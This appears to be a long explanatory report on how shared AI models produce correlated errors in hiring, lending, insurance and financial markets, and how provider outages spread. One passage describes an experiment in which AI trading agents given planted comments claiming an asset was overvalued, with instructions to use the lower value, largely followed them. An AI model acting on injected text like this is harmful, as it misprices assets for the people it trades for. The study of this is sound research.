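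Training on a firm's own records is a more promising way to make its model's mistakes differ from its rivals'. A lender that finetunes a model on its own borrowers' repayments gives the model information that rivals lack. Pymetrics did something similar when it trained models on each client's employees. The benefit will be small if two lenders have similar borrowers, because their models will learn similar patterns. None of these experiments gave two real competitors the same foundation model, let each add its own instructions and records, and then counted the people both misjudged.

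### Why a second model is a weak check

A firm might try to catch its model's mistakes by having a second model make the same decisions. Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 wrong. The table shows what happens if people review every case where the second model disagrees, using the approximate error rates and overlaps that Hossain and colleagues found.

| Second model | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct decisions queried |
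|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 74 | 6 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, with the overlap of leading models | 31 | 49 | 31 |
| Small model, 66% accurate, with little overlap | 44 | 36 | 304 |

The second leading model misses most of the mistakes because it makes them too. A much weaker model catches more of them, but people then have to review 348 cases instead of 62. Disagreement between two leading models is still useful, since half of the decisions they disagree on are wrong. Their agreement is much less reassuring than it looks, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that a manager can mistake a shared failure for confirmation.

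Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. The nine models Kohli tested had an average error correlation of 0.39 when judging how one sentence relates to another, so they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model, and in two further tests the best model beat the majority vote.

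A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's AI model can get a second check by applying to a rival that uses a different model. But if hiring models' errors overlapped as much as those of the leading models did in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the rival would wrongly reject most of the same applicants.

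## Are the same job applicants rejected everywhere?

A vendor that screens applicants for many employers can see whether several of them rejected the same person, which an employer can't tell from its own records. In 2026, researchers published the first large study of such vendor records, using data from the hiring vendor pymetrics.

### Measuring systemic rejection

The 2022 measure by Bommasani and colleagues, described earlier, in effect divides how often one person fails at every firm by how often randomly chosen people, a different one at each firm, would all fail. A ratio above 1 means that people fail at every firm more often than chance would produce.

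The ratio works equally well for human decisions, and for both individuals and groups. In the 2022 experiments with census data, it stayed close to 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals, so an auditor who compared only racial groups would have missed most of the overlap.

### The pymetrics records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, Pymetrics, screened all the applications. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

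Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics trains each of its models to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers count the other 42% as rejected, because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and recruiters are unlikely to look at people the model doesn't recommend. These are small models built for particular jobs, so the results may not apply to a foundation model that reads CVs.

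Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone plays badly while ill, those results count in every pymetrics application they make during that time.

Of the 555 models, 42 served more than one employer. But only 142 pairs of employers shared a model, about 1% of the possible pairs, and very few people applied to both employers in such a pair. Most of the overlap must therefore come from different models that score the same games in similar ways.

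### More rejections than chance predicts

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The table compares these figures with an earlier study by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 American firms, nearly all in the Fortune 500, and recorded which led to a callback.

| | Rejected everywhere after four applications | Rejected everywhere after ten applications |
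|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics, observed | 10% | 4% |
| Pymetrics, if decisions were independent | roughly 3–6% | roughly 0.02–0.1% |
| Fictitious applications, observed | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Fictitious applications, if decisions were independent | 33.3% | 6.4% |

The second row is a rough calculation that assumes every position rejects between 42% and 50% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues use a more exact baseline. They multiply the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then average the results across people. The observed rate was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

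The 4% figure gets the most attention, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 applicants who made exactly ten applications. The 10% figure is more reliable because 35,712 people made four applications, and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation. About 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position in the four years, so they had no second pymetrics decision to compare with the first.

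In the study with fictitious applications, rejections matched what would be expected if employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap in rejections at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed the fictitious CVs to be about equally attractive. Employers therefore had little reason to agree on which applicants were weak. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters would often reject the same people even without sharing any software.

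Real applicants, unlike the fictitious ones, also decide how often to apply. Someone who gets a job after a few applications stops looking, so the group that makes ten applications probably includes more people whom employers keep rejecting for good reasons.

The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the rejections were mistakes. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. To isolate the effect of sharing a vendor, researchers would need to give the same real applicants several vendors' tests and compare the results.

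### Would it help to apply more widely?

The figures for four and ten applications are consistent with 4% of applicants being rejected everywhere and the rest having an independent 50% chance at each application. After four applications, 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5⁴, or 10%, would have no recommendation. After ten, 4.1% would have none, and nearly all of them would be applicants who are rejected everywhere.

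A pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same games, so Bommasani and colleagues could check whether any applicant would be rejected by every model. They asked the company to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 people. At least one model recommended each of them. The least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11%. If that person applied to ten positions with models picked at random, the chance of ten rejections would be about one in three. For someone recommended by half the models, it would be about one in a thousand.

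Because nobody can apply for 495 jobs across different countries and professions, the researchers also gave each person a more realistic list of models that shared at least one real applicant with the models that had already scored the person. These lists averaged 145 models. People who picked from them at random would need 25 applications to bring the average chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Even then, they would only have joined the candidates a recruiter might consider, of whom there are about 1,400 for an average position.

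### Racial disparities that the totals hide

American regulators look for adverse impact, which exists when a group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the overall rates show no adverse impact.

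When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants at 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended both groups at these positions as often as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

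Totals can hide racial gaps in individual jobs because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, while the finance model recommends 30% and 60%. If each group applies equally to both jobs, the tool recommends 55% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants overall. These totals pass the test, even though the finance model recommends Black applicants half as often as White applicants.

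An earlier analysis by Pymetrics pooled all the company's positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. The company also tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

The true number of affected positions may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 people did. They don't know what causes the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and she notes that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. The models may also favour people who resemble a client's existing staff. Adverse impact can prompt an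 investigation but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

Creel, a co-author of the study, warned that a dominant vendor's "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector", Lichtenberg reports. The study's results on race support her warning only in part. Almost nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants, so someone screened by a biased model at one employer could be screened by a fairer one at the next. The study doesn't show that pymetrics screened out the same Black applicants everywhere.

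### Is rejection everywhere a special wrong?

Hedden and Raghavan recount a case from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm applied for one job after another without success, then learned that all the employers were using the same hiring algorithm. It seemed to have detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. If just one employer had used the algorithm, he could have tried the others.

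In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions are of special moral concern when the same arbitrary reason counts against a person across a wide range of opportunities, but usually not when they come from a single employer. On their view, this broad exclusion is wrong even if the people shut out share no race, sex or other social identity, so a law against discrimination would not fully solve the problem.

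In a later manuscript, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce the number shut out, and not merely shut out different people. She favours adding some randomness to screening. The main reply to her argument disputes that the number would fall, holding that using many different algorithms would only change who misses out.

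### The same number of people without jobs

If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, however the employers choose. Hedden and Raghavan use this to argue that a shared algorithm doesn't increase exclusion. If firms take turns hiring the top remaining candidate from one shared ranking, an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because higher-ranked candidates drop out as they find jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had already conceded in 2022 that some people must be rejected everywhere when applicants outnumber jobs.

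Creel's argument concerns screening, where she counts people as having had a chance only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to sport, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They add that getting through a screening stage is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. But the comparison fits pymetrics badly, because applicants can't improve their results for 330 days after playing its games. If they apply for a second job in that time, their chance of passing the screen is already settled.

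One biased algorithm can shut out a whole social group if every firm uses it, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that 90 different algorithms could also do so without all sharing the bias, because separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them low. Someone who comes second on every list gets no job if each firm has a different favourite and hires one person. If we know nothing about the algorithms' biases, any given group is equally likely to miss out whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones. Sharing is riskier if every available algorithm ranks some group last. If none does, a single shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but separate algorithms still could. The disparities at pymetrics were far milder than a ranking that puts everyone in a group last.

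Another version of the objection is about fair chances. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something they can't divide should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants' claims aren't equal, because some are better qualified. Even if the better of two applicants ought to have a 90% chance and the other 10%, choosing the better one comes closer to that than tossing a coin.

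They are less convincing about what happens over time. A shared ranking might leave the same people jobless every year, but they say any decent algorithm will respond to recent job performance and new qualifications. But someone without a job has no recent performance to show. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment itself reduces the chance of an interview, so an algorithm that updates its rankings could rank these people even lower.

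### Who gets the jobs

Sharing an algorithm changes who gets hired, even if the number of jobs stays the same. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* compares a market where all firms see the same imperfect score for each applicant with one where each firm assesses applicants independently.

Suppose there are jobs for half the applicants, and the errors in the score have half the standard deviation of applicants' true quality, with both normally distributed. If all firms use the same score, an applicant better than 60% of the field gets a job 69% of the time, while one better than only 40% gets a job 31% of the time. If many firms judge independently, these chances approach 100% and zero. A strong applicant needs only one firm to recognize their quality, and with enough firms, one almost certainly will. Firms also require a higher score, because each applicant has many chances to reach it, so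 weaker applicants rarely do.

Peng and Garg also find an advantage for applicants in the shared system. Everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because all firms see the same score, and an applicant who is good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them. With independent firms, more of the successful applicants have to settle for a firm lower on their list. Some applicants therefore have a better chance of getting their favourite job under the shared system, but a better chance of getting any job when firms are independent. A person with no savings would probably prefer the better chance of any job.

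When each institution assesses applicants independently, those who can afford more applications also have an advantage. In American college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications through the main shared system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Extra applications help much less when every college uses the same score.

These results assume that very large errors are rare. If firms often greatly overestimate applicants, the jobs go to whoever had the luckiest assessment. Peng and Garg later showed that, in that case, a large market of independent firms does no better than choosing at random.

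### Could one algorithm combine them all?

Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of information a better objection to sharing than exclusion is, though they doubt it is decisive. Real evaluators make some of the same mistakes, so having many evaluators helps less. A vendor could also average the firms' separate assessments into one shared score. In the example above, averaging 25 independent scores would cut the typical error to a fifth, and the applicant who is better than 60% of the field would get a job 99% of the time.

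In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms hired the best people when they shared a combined score, did almost as well when they judged independently, and did worse when they shared a single ordinary score. Sharing a combined score works better than judging independently because every decision uses all the assessments, whereas an independent firm uses only its own.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this may not be practical. Someone has to produce the separate assessments, and collecting the opinion of every firm's hiring manager would defeat the purpose of buying software. A combined score also doesn't resolve Creel and Hellman's concern. It is wrong less often, but any applicant it underrates is still underrated at every firm.

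For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop learning. If the first few recruits from an unusual background happen to do badly, firms that learn from the same records may all stop hiring such people and never discover that the early results were bad luck. If five firms learned separately and each had a 20% chance of giving up on such applicants, all five would do so only about once in 3,000 cases.

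Hedden and Raghavan prove that when each user picks whichever option looks best so far, separate systems are more likely than a shared one to identify the better of two options over a long enough period. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms also did better than one ordinary shared algorithm, and pooling all the initial information led to the best hires. They add that large platforms such as LinkedIn already deliberately show some lower-ranked options to check whether their estimates are wrong.

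### Interviews, loans and insurance

The argument from a fixed number of jobs works best for things only one applicant can get, such as a particular job, college place or flat. Interviews are different because an employer can vary how many it holds, and several employers can interview the same person. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues described earlier, far more applicants got no interview when firms shared a model, even though each firm held as many interviews as before.

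Such crowding can also leave jobs empty. In the example from Baek and colleagues given earlier, two firms that both interview the top 20% of applicants hire far fewer people than firms that split the top 40% between them. To hire as many people, firms that interview the same applicants would each have to interview the whole top 40%. So the number of people hired stays fixed only if firms keep interviewing until they have filled every job. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge in a note that crowding could cause some searches to fail.

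They extend their argument to loans, reasoning that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a lender that can raise more money will usually want to lend to everyone it considers safe. Suppose 1,000 people each want one loan and apply to three lenders, and 800 of them would repay. Each lender wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones.

| | One shared model | Three independent models |
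|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused everywhere | 80 | about 1 |
| Bad borrowers who get a loan | 20 | 54 |
| Total loans | 740 | 853 |
| Share of loans that default | 2.7% | 6.4% |

In this market, sharing a model raises the number of people without a loan from 147 to 260, and most of the additional people are good borrowers. But independent lenders make 34 more bad loans than lenders that share a model, because a bad borrower needs only one lender to approve them by mistake. If a default costs more than about 2.3 times what a good loan earns, the independent lenders make less money as a group than those sharing a model. They would probably then tighten their standards, and some good borrowers would again be rejected by every lender. The argument that the number of people without a loan is fixed is therefore wrong about this market as it stands, but lenders' reactions could make it partly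 right.

Insurers with enough capital can also sell one more policy without turning another customer away. The harm may then be a high price instead of a refusal. Suppose every customer costs $1,000 a year to insure, and an insurer's model is equally likely to estimate $800 or $1,200. If five insurers share the model and charge its estimate, half their customers pay $1,200 wherever they go.

If the five insurers use independent models, all five overestimate the cost of only 3% of customers. The insurers would lose money if they charged their own estimates, since customers would nearly always buy from one that had guessed too low. To break even, they would have to add $187.50 to every quote. About 97% of customers would then pay $987.50, close to their true cost, and the other 3% would pay $1,387.50. In this example, independent models make overcharging much rarer, though no more people get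 insured.

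## Could shared models make financial markets move together?

When insurers share a model's mistake, it harms their customers. In a stock market, each trade also changes the price everyone else sees, so funds that use the same model can move the market they are trying to predict.

### From a shared forecast to a falling price

Suppose a company publishes accounts that are hard to interpret, and 100 funds each decide whether to buy or sell $10 million of its shares. If they decide independently and are as likely to buy as to sell, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical gap between purchases and sales is about $100 million. If all 100 follow a model that gives them the same answer, the gap is $1 billion. If only 30 follow the model and the rest decide independently, the typical gap is about $310 million.

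If $1 billion of net selling lowers the price by 1%, the independent funds typically move it by 0.1% and the funds with a shared model by 1%. If the shared model is wrong and the company's value hasn't changed, buying at the lower price should be profitable, but the funds that would usually buy are selling too.

Losses can then force more sales. Say the funds still hold $10 billion of the shares, bought with $7.5 billion of borrowed money, and their lenders won't finance more than three-quarters of a holding. After a 1% fall, the shares are worth $9.9 billion and the funds' own stake has shrunk from $2.5 billion to $2.4 billion. With that stake, they can hold only $9.6 billion of shares, so they must sell another $300 million. This lowers the price by a further 0.3% and forces more sales, leaving the price down about 1.4% in total. If investors are nervous and fewer are willing to buy, the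 first $1 billion of sales might lower the price by 2%, and the total fall would then be 5%.

The second half of this chain depends on debt and would work the same way if a rumour had started the selling. The first half is harmful only if the model is wrong, because if the accounts are bad, funds that sell together bring the price down to the right level sooner.

Economists use "herding" more narrowly, to mean that traders ignore their own information and copy others. But funds that share a model can all sell at once without looking at each other's trades. Much of the disagreement about AI and herding comes from treating copying and simultaneous selling as the same thing.

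### When banks cut lending together

A shared model can also make banks cut lending at the same time. Suppose five banks each lend to 200 restaurants, and all the loans are due for renewal. The banks use the same credit model, which raises its forecast of restaurant defaults from 3% to 6%. The banks accept at most 5%, so none of them renews the loans, and 200 of the 1,000 restaurants can't repay without a new loan. The default rate reaches 20%, which makes the model's forecast look too optimistic. If only one bank had used the model, about 40 of its customers would have needed a new loan to repay, and most could have borrowed from the other four banks.

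This happens over months and harms borrowers who may be financially sound. It can happen much faster when the borrowers are funds. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lectures on financial crises, notes that banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. In a crisis, their systems might call in loans and withdraw funding within minutes, and the funds that lose the money would have to sell assets. The evidence below is about trading, so it is a poor guide to how often banks would tighten lending together.

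### Do AI traders copy each other?

In the best-known experiment, AI traders copied earlier trades less than people did. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested four language models on a task that other economists had given to 32 finance professionals in London. In the task, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the asset's value, and the hint is right 70% of the time.

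In the first version, the price fully reflects past trades. After one purchase it is 70, and a trader with a bad hint should value the asset at 50 and sell, so traders never gain by copying earlier trades. In the second version, whoever sets the price doubts that there is any news, so the price moves slowly and is only about 58 after two purchases. A trader with a bad hint should then value the asset at about 69 and buy, because the earlier purchases are stronger evidence than the hint.

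The models followed their own hints in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of their hint in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they tended to bet against the crowd.

Acting independently reduced the models' earnings. After Hansen and Lee told them when copying was profitable, their expected earnings in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. They then copied in 47% of decisions, although it was the best choice in 82% according to theory. A fund seeking profits would probably give its model similar guidance, so the low rate of copying may not carry over to real markets.

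Another test in the same paper is more worrying for firms that share a model. Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Amazon's Nova Pro and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly coped. If every fund had used Claude 3.5, they would all have made the same mistake at the same time without herding.

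The main experiment gives each trader a separate hint, so it can't detect the risk that traders will interpret the same information in the same way. Real funds often read the same news. A hundred funds that never copy anyone but interpret an article identically would pass the herding test and still all sell together. Hansen and Lee say they leave this problem to other research.

### Do they react to the same news in the same way?

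Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, came closer to testing it. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value could explain. This left each model's reaction to everything else, such as recent price trends and analysts' opinions. When many models trade, these leftover reactions cancel out if they are independent, but if they are correlated, some of the error remains however many models there are.

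If the reactions of N models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Averaging over a very large number of such models would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 31%, while averaging over 100 independent models would reduce it by 90%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory for agents built on one foundation model, though its numbers are only illustrative. The same Lee also co-wrote the herding experiment.

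The correlation was higher between more capable models, while models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than models from different providers. That fits the earlier evidence on shared errors, but the result rests on 21 pairs drawn from seven models. Because each model appears in six pairs, they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, and the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of sharing a provider.

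Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely. The AI traders' similarity helped in this case because they were right about the value. When all the traders were AI, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

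The result reversed when every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. A trader who believes the comments puts the value at about 92–96 and sells when it should buy. With only AI traders, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

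The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. A real fund would not normally treat market gossip as a command. The experiment never mixed different models in one market, so it can't show whether variety would have helped. Under the paper's own theory, it would help only partly, because mixing models removes the similarity that comes from shared training but not the similarity that comes from reading the same news or running out of cash at the same time. If so, two funds that use different models but read the same news feed could be more alike than two that share a model but read different feeds.

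McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, compared share-price predictions for technology, car and communications companies from eight language models developed in the United States, Europe and China. The predictions tended to rise and fall together, which McClellan considers most dangerous over short periods, when many funds might buy or sell at once. But the study doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the models agreed because they shared errors or because they were right. It also didn't test trades based on the predictions, so it can't show how they would affect a market.

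Other laboratory markets provide mixed evidence. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do, but their final wealth varied less than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans* (2025) also found less variety in strategy among GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents than among people. According to *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders act on their stated expectations more directly than people do, so those with similar expectations will probably make similar trades.

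### Where the 18–54% estimate comes from

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates that AI makes the worst market losses 18–54% larger. If the worst losses would average 10% without AI, they would average between 11.8% and 15.4% with it. The paper uses data on 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024, but the estimate comes from a model of trading.

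In the model, AI traders share some of the same errors, so their trades push prices away from companies' true value. These prices then change the companies, for instance by making borrowing more expensive, and AI systems that retrain on the new data make the error worse. The size of this loop, r, is the share of investors using AI, times the similarity of their signals, times the strength of the feedback from prices to companies, divided by the effect of a trade on the price. The loop multiplies losses by 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so the loop would make losses 18% to 54% larger.

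None of these ingredients comes from a record of who used AI:

- **Adoption, 70%.** Meng and Chen infer this from how much managers' portfolios grew alike. They also count mentions of terms such as "artificial intelligence" in all companies' regulatory filings, which rose from 196 filings in 2013 to 7,648 in 2020. A company can mention AI without using it to trade.
- **Similarity of signals, 0.60.** Pairs of managers that disclosed using AI had returns that differed 36% less than those of other pairs. Similar managers may simply own similar shares.
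- **Feedback, 0.28.** This comes from how long prices stay away from estimates of companies' value. Meng and Chen acknowledge that the same pattern could arise from investors gradually learning.

The growth in similarity is real but small. On a scale from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (identical portfolios), the average pair of managers scored 0.089 before late 2016 and 0.100 from then until the end of 2022. The overlap in managers' ten largest holdings rose more, from 38% to 52%. Index funds, or the growth of a few huge technology companies, could have produced much of this. Meng and Chen adjust for both and still find a link with AI, but they measure a manager's openness to technology by its holdings of the 50 most popular shares before 2016. The portfolios of managers who like popular shares would have grown more alike as those shares grew, even without AI.

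Their yearly count of AI mentions has a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity. They report this as significant at the 1% level, but with at most 12 yearly observations, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Two series that both rise over a decade will also often be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The final step has a deeper problem, which is that losses in Meng and Chen's formula grow when a trade moves the price less, the opposite of what happened in the forced-selling example above. The three central estimates multiply to 0.118. Turning that into 0.15–0.35 requires a price effect between 0.78 and 0.34, so the top of the range relies on trades having a small effect on prices. The paper describes this smaller price effect as a market losing its depth, although its own table defines the price effect as the inverse of depth. The 18–54%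 is therefore best read as the output of one disputable formula, not as something observed in the holdings.

The main tests also stop in 2022, before fund managers had much chance to use ChatGPT or its successors. Any evidence they provide about AI is therefore about earlier machine learning.

### Has it already happened?

No public investigation seems to have traced a market crash to funds that shared a language model. Meng and Chen mention the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index in one day in August 2024, and the 67% jump in the taxi company Lyft's shares after a typing error in its results. The Lyft case shows how quickly traders can act on the same false number, but neither episode is evidence that traders used the same AI. Meng and Chen had no data on trading within the day, so their minute-by-minute figures for the Nikkei crash come from their model.

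Simpler software offers good precedents. Danielsson points to the crash of October 19, 1987. Portfolio insurance, a strategy that automatically sold shares as prices fell, contributed to the crash because every fall produced more selling. In August 2007, funds that had separately arrived at similar mathematical strategies unwound them at the same time. Ross and colleagues recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion of market value.

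Language models have not caused a market crash, but that is weak reassurance because few institutions let them control money. European asset managers use AI mainly to support human decisions, according to Cecchetti and colleagues. Few British firms expected AI agents to execute trades within a year. Human approval may slow a rush to sell, but it won't prevent one if managers all receive and accept the same advice.

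### How worried are the authorities?

Financial authorities have warned for several years that AI could make markets move together. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, said that wide use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. The International Monetary Fund listed herding that year among the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets, according to slides published by the Bank of Finland (2026). The same slides cite the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which in 2025 linked correlated trading to reliance on a small number of providers. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk". However, a Federal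 Reserve speech later in 2025 said that AI trading could both increase and decrease stability.

The fullest assessment is a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board by Cecchetti and colleagues, whose views are their own and not the board's. Besides the uniform reactions described earlier, they worry about rare events. AI models are trained on historical data, which contains few crises, so they may all underestimate the same danger. When news of that danger arrives, the models could all revise their estimates at once and set off a run, even if the event never happens. Cecchetti and colleagues still think that adjusting existing financial rules will probably be enough.

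Danielsson argues that the state of the financial system when a shock arrives matters more than the size of the shock. He objects to the usual lists of dangers, such as correlated positions, cyberattacks and fast trading, because "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis". In the example at the start of this section, the same $1 billion of sales led to a fall of 1.4% in a calm market and 5% in a nervous one. An assessment that measured only how similar the funds' models were would give both markets the same score.

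He does count shared models among four basic weaknesses, alongside cyberattacks during a crisis, supervisors who can't keep up with firms' AI, and AI that manages banks' cash. Cash management matters because institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other, when each must decide whether to run or stay. An institution that expects the others to stay can hold on or even buy at low prices, and AI then steadies the market. If it expects the others to run, it needs to get out first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

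Systems built on the same model are more likely to interpret market signals the same way and reach the same decision. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI could stabilise or destabilise the financial system, depending partly on the severity of the shock and the objectives that firms give the AI. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. People at central banks decide whether to lend to troubled institutions, and an AI system that predicts their help will come too late is more likely to withdraw money. Supervisors who use the same models as the banks may also fail to foresee the problem, because they would share the banks' blind spots.

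### Is this new?

Financial firms shared models long before AI. Before the 2008 crisis, investors around the world relied on a few agencies' ratings of mortgage securities, and when the agencies cut those ratings, many holders had to sell. Banks have also long used similar formulas to limit their risk, so a rise in volatility can lead them all to sell at once. Most firms buy their data from the same few vendors. A market full of AI should therefore be compared with this one, not with a market where every firm decides independently. AI might even make a fund's trades less like its rivals' if the fund uses it to analyze a company's accounts instead of relying on a rating that everybody uses.

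People don't reliably make diverse decisions either. In the experiment that Hansen and Lee repeated, professionals followed their own information only about half the time. AI could reduce panics caused by people watching others sell, but increase panics caused by interpreting the same news in the same way. The experiments support both effects, but no study has measured them together in a real market, so nobody knows which is larger.

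However, AI is harder to predict than the older systems. Portfolio insurance followed a published rule, so an analyst who knew how many funds used it could have estimated how much they would sell after a 5% fall. A language model has no such rule, and its reaction may depend on the wording of a news story or, as with the red and green hints, on a detail that should make no difference.

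## What happens when a shared provider fails or changes its model?

A language model's reactions are hard to predict even when the model stays the same. A provider can also fail its clients in four ways: the service stops, an update changes the model's behaviour, an attacker gains access to its systems, or a government or the provider itself cuts clients off. Clients have different options in each case. A bank will know within minutes that its model has gone offline, but it may not find out for months that the model has begun to reject the wrong borrowers.

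### When the service stops

In the first hours of an outage, a client can save work for later, hand urgent cases to its staff, or switch to another provider if it has already connected and tested one. It can't repair the fault and usually doesn't know when the service will return. How fast the backlog grows depends on how much of the work staff can still do by hand. If a lender gets 1,000 applications a day and its staff can decide 100 by hand, a one-day outage leaves 900 people waiting and a ten-day outage leaves 9,000.

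The best-measured failure of shared software was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which didn't involve a language model. The update went out on July 19, 2024, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on them. Parametrix, which insures firms against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its rivals recovered sooner from the same fault.

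The cloud outages of 2025 were shorter because clients' own machines still worked. On October 20, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted services for about 15 hours. The trading apps Coinbase and Robinhood had trouble. On November 18, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, failed for several hours after a file used by its bot-detection model doubled in size. Many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude, which have different developers but both relied on Cloudflare.

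Outages at AI developers have also mostly lasted hours. The table gives some of the longer or better-documented ones.

| Outage | Duration | Published cause |
|---|---|---|
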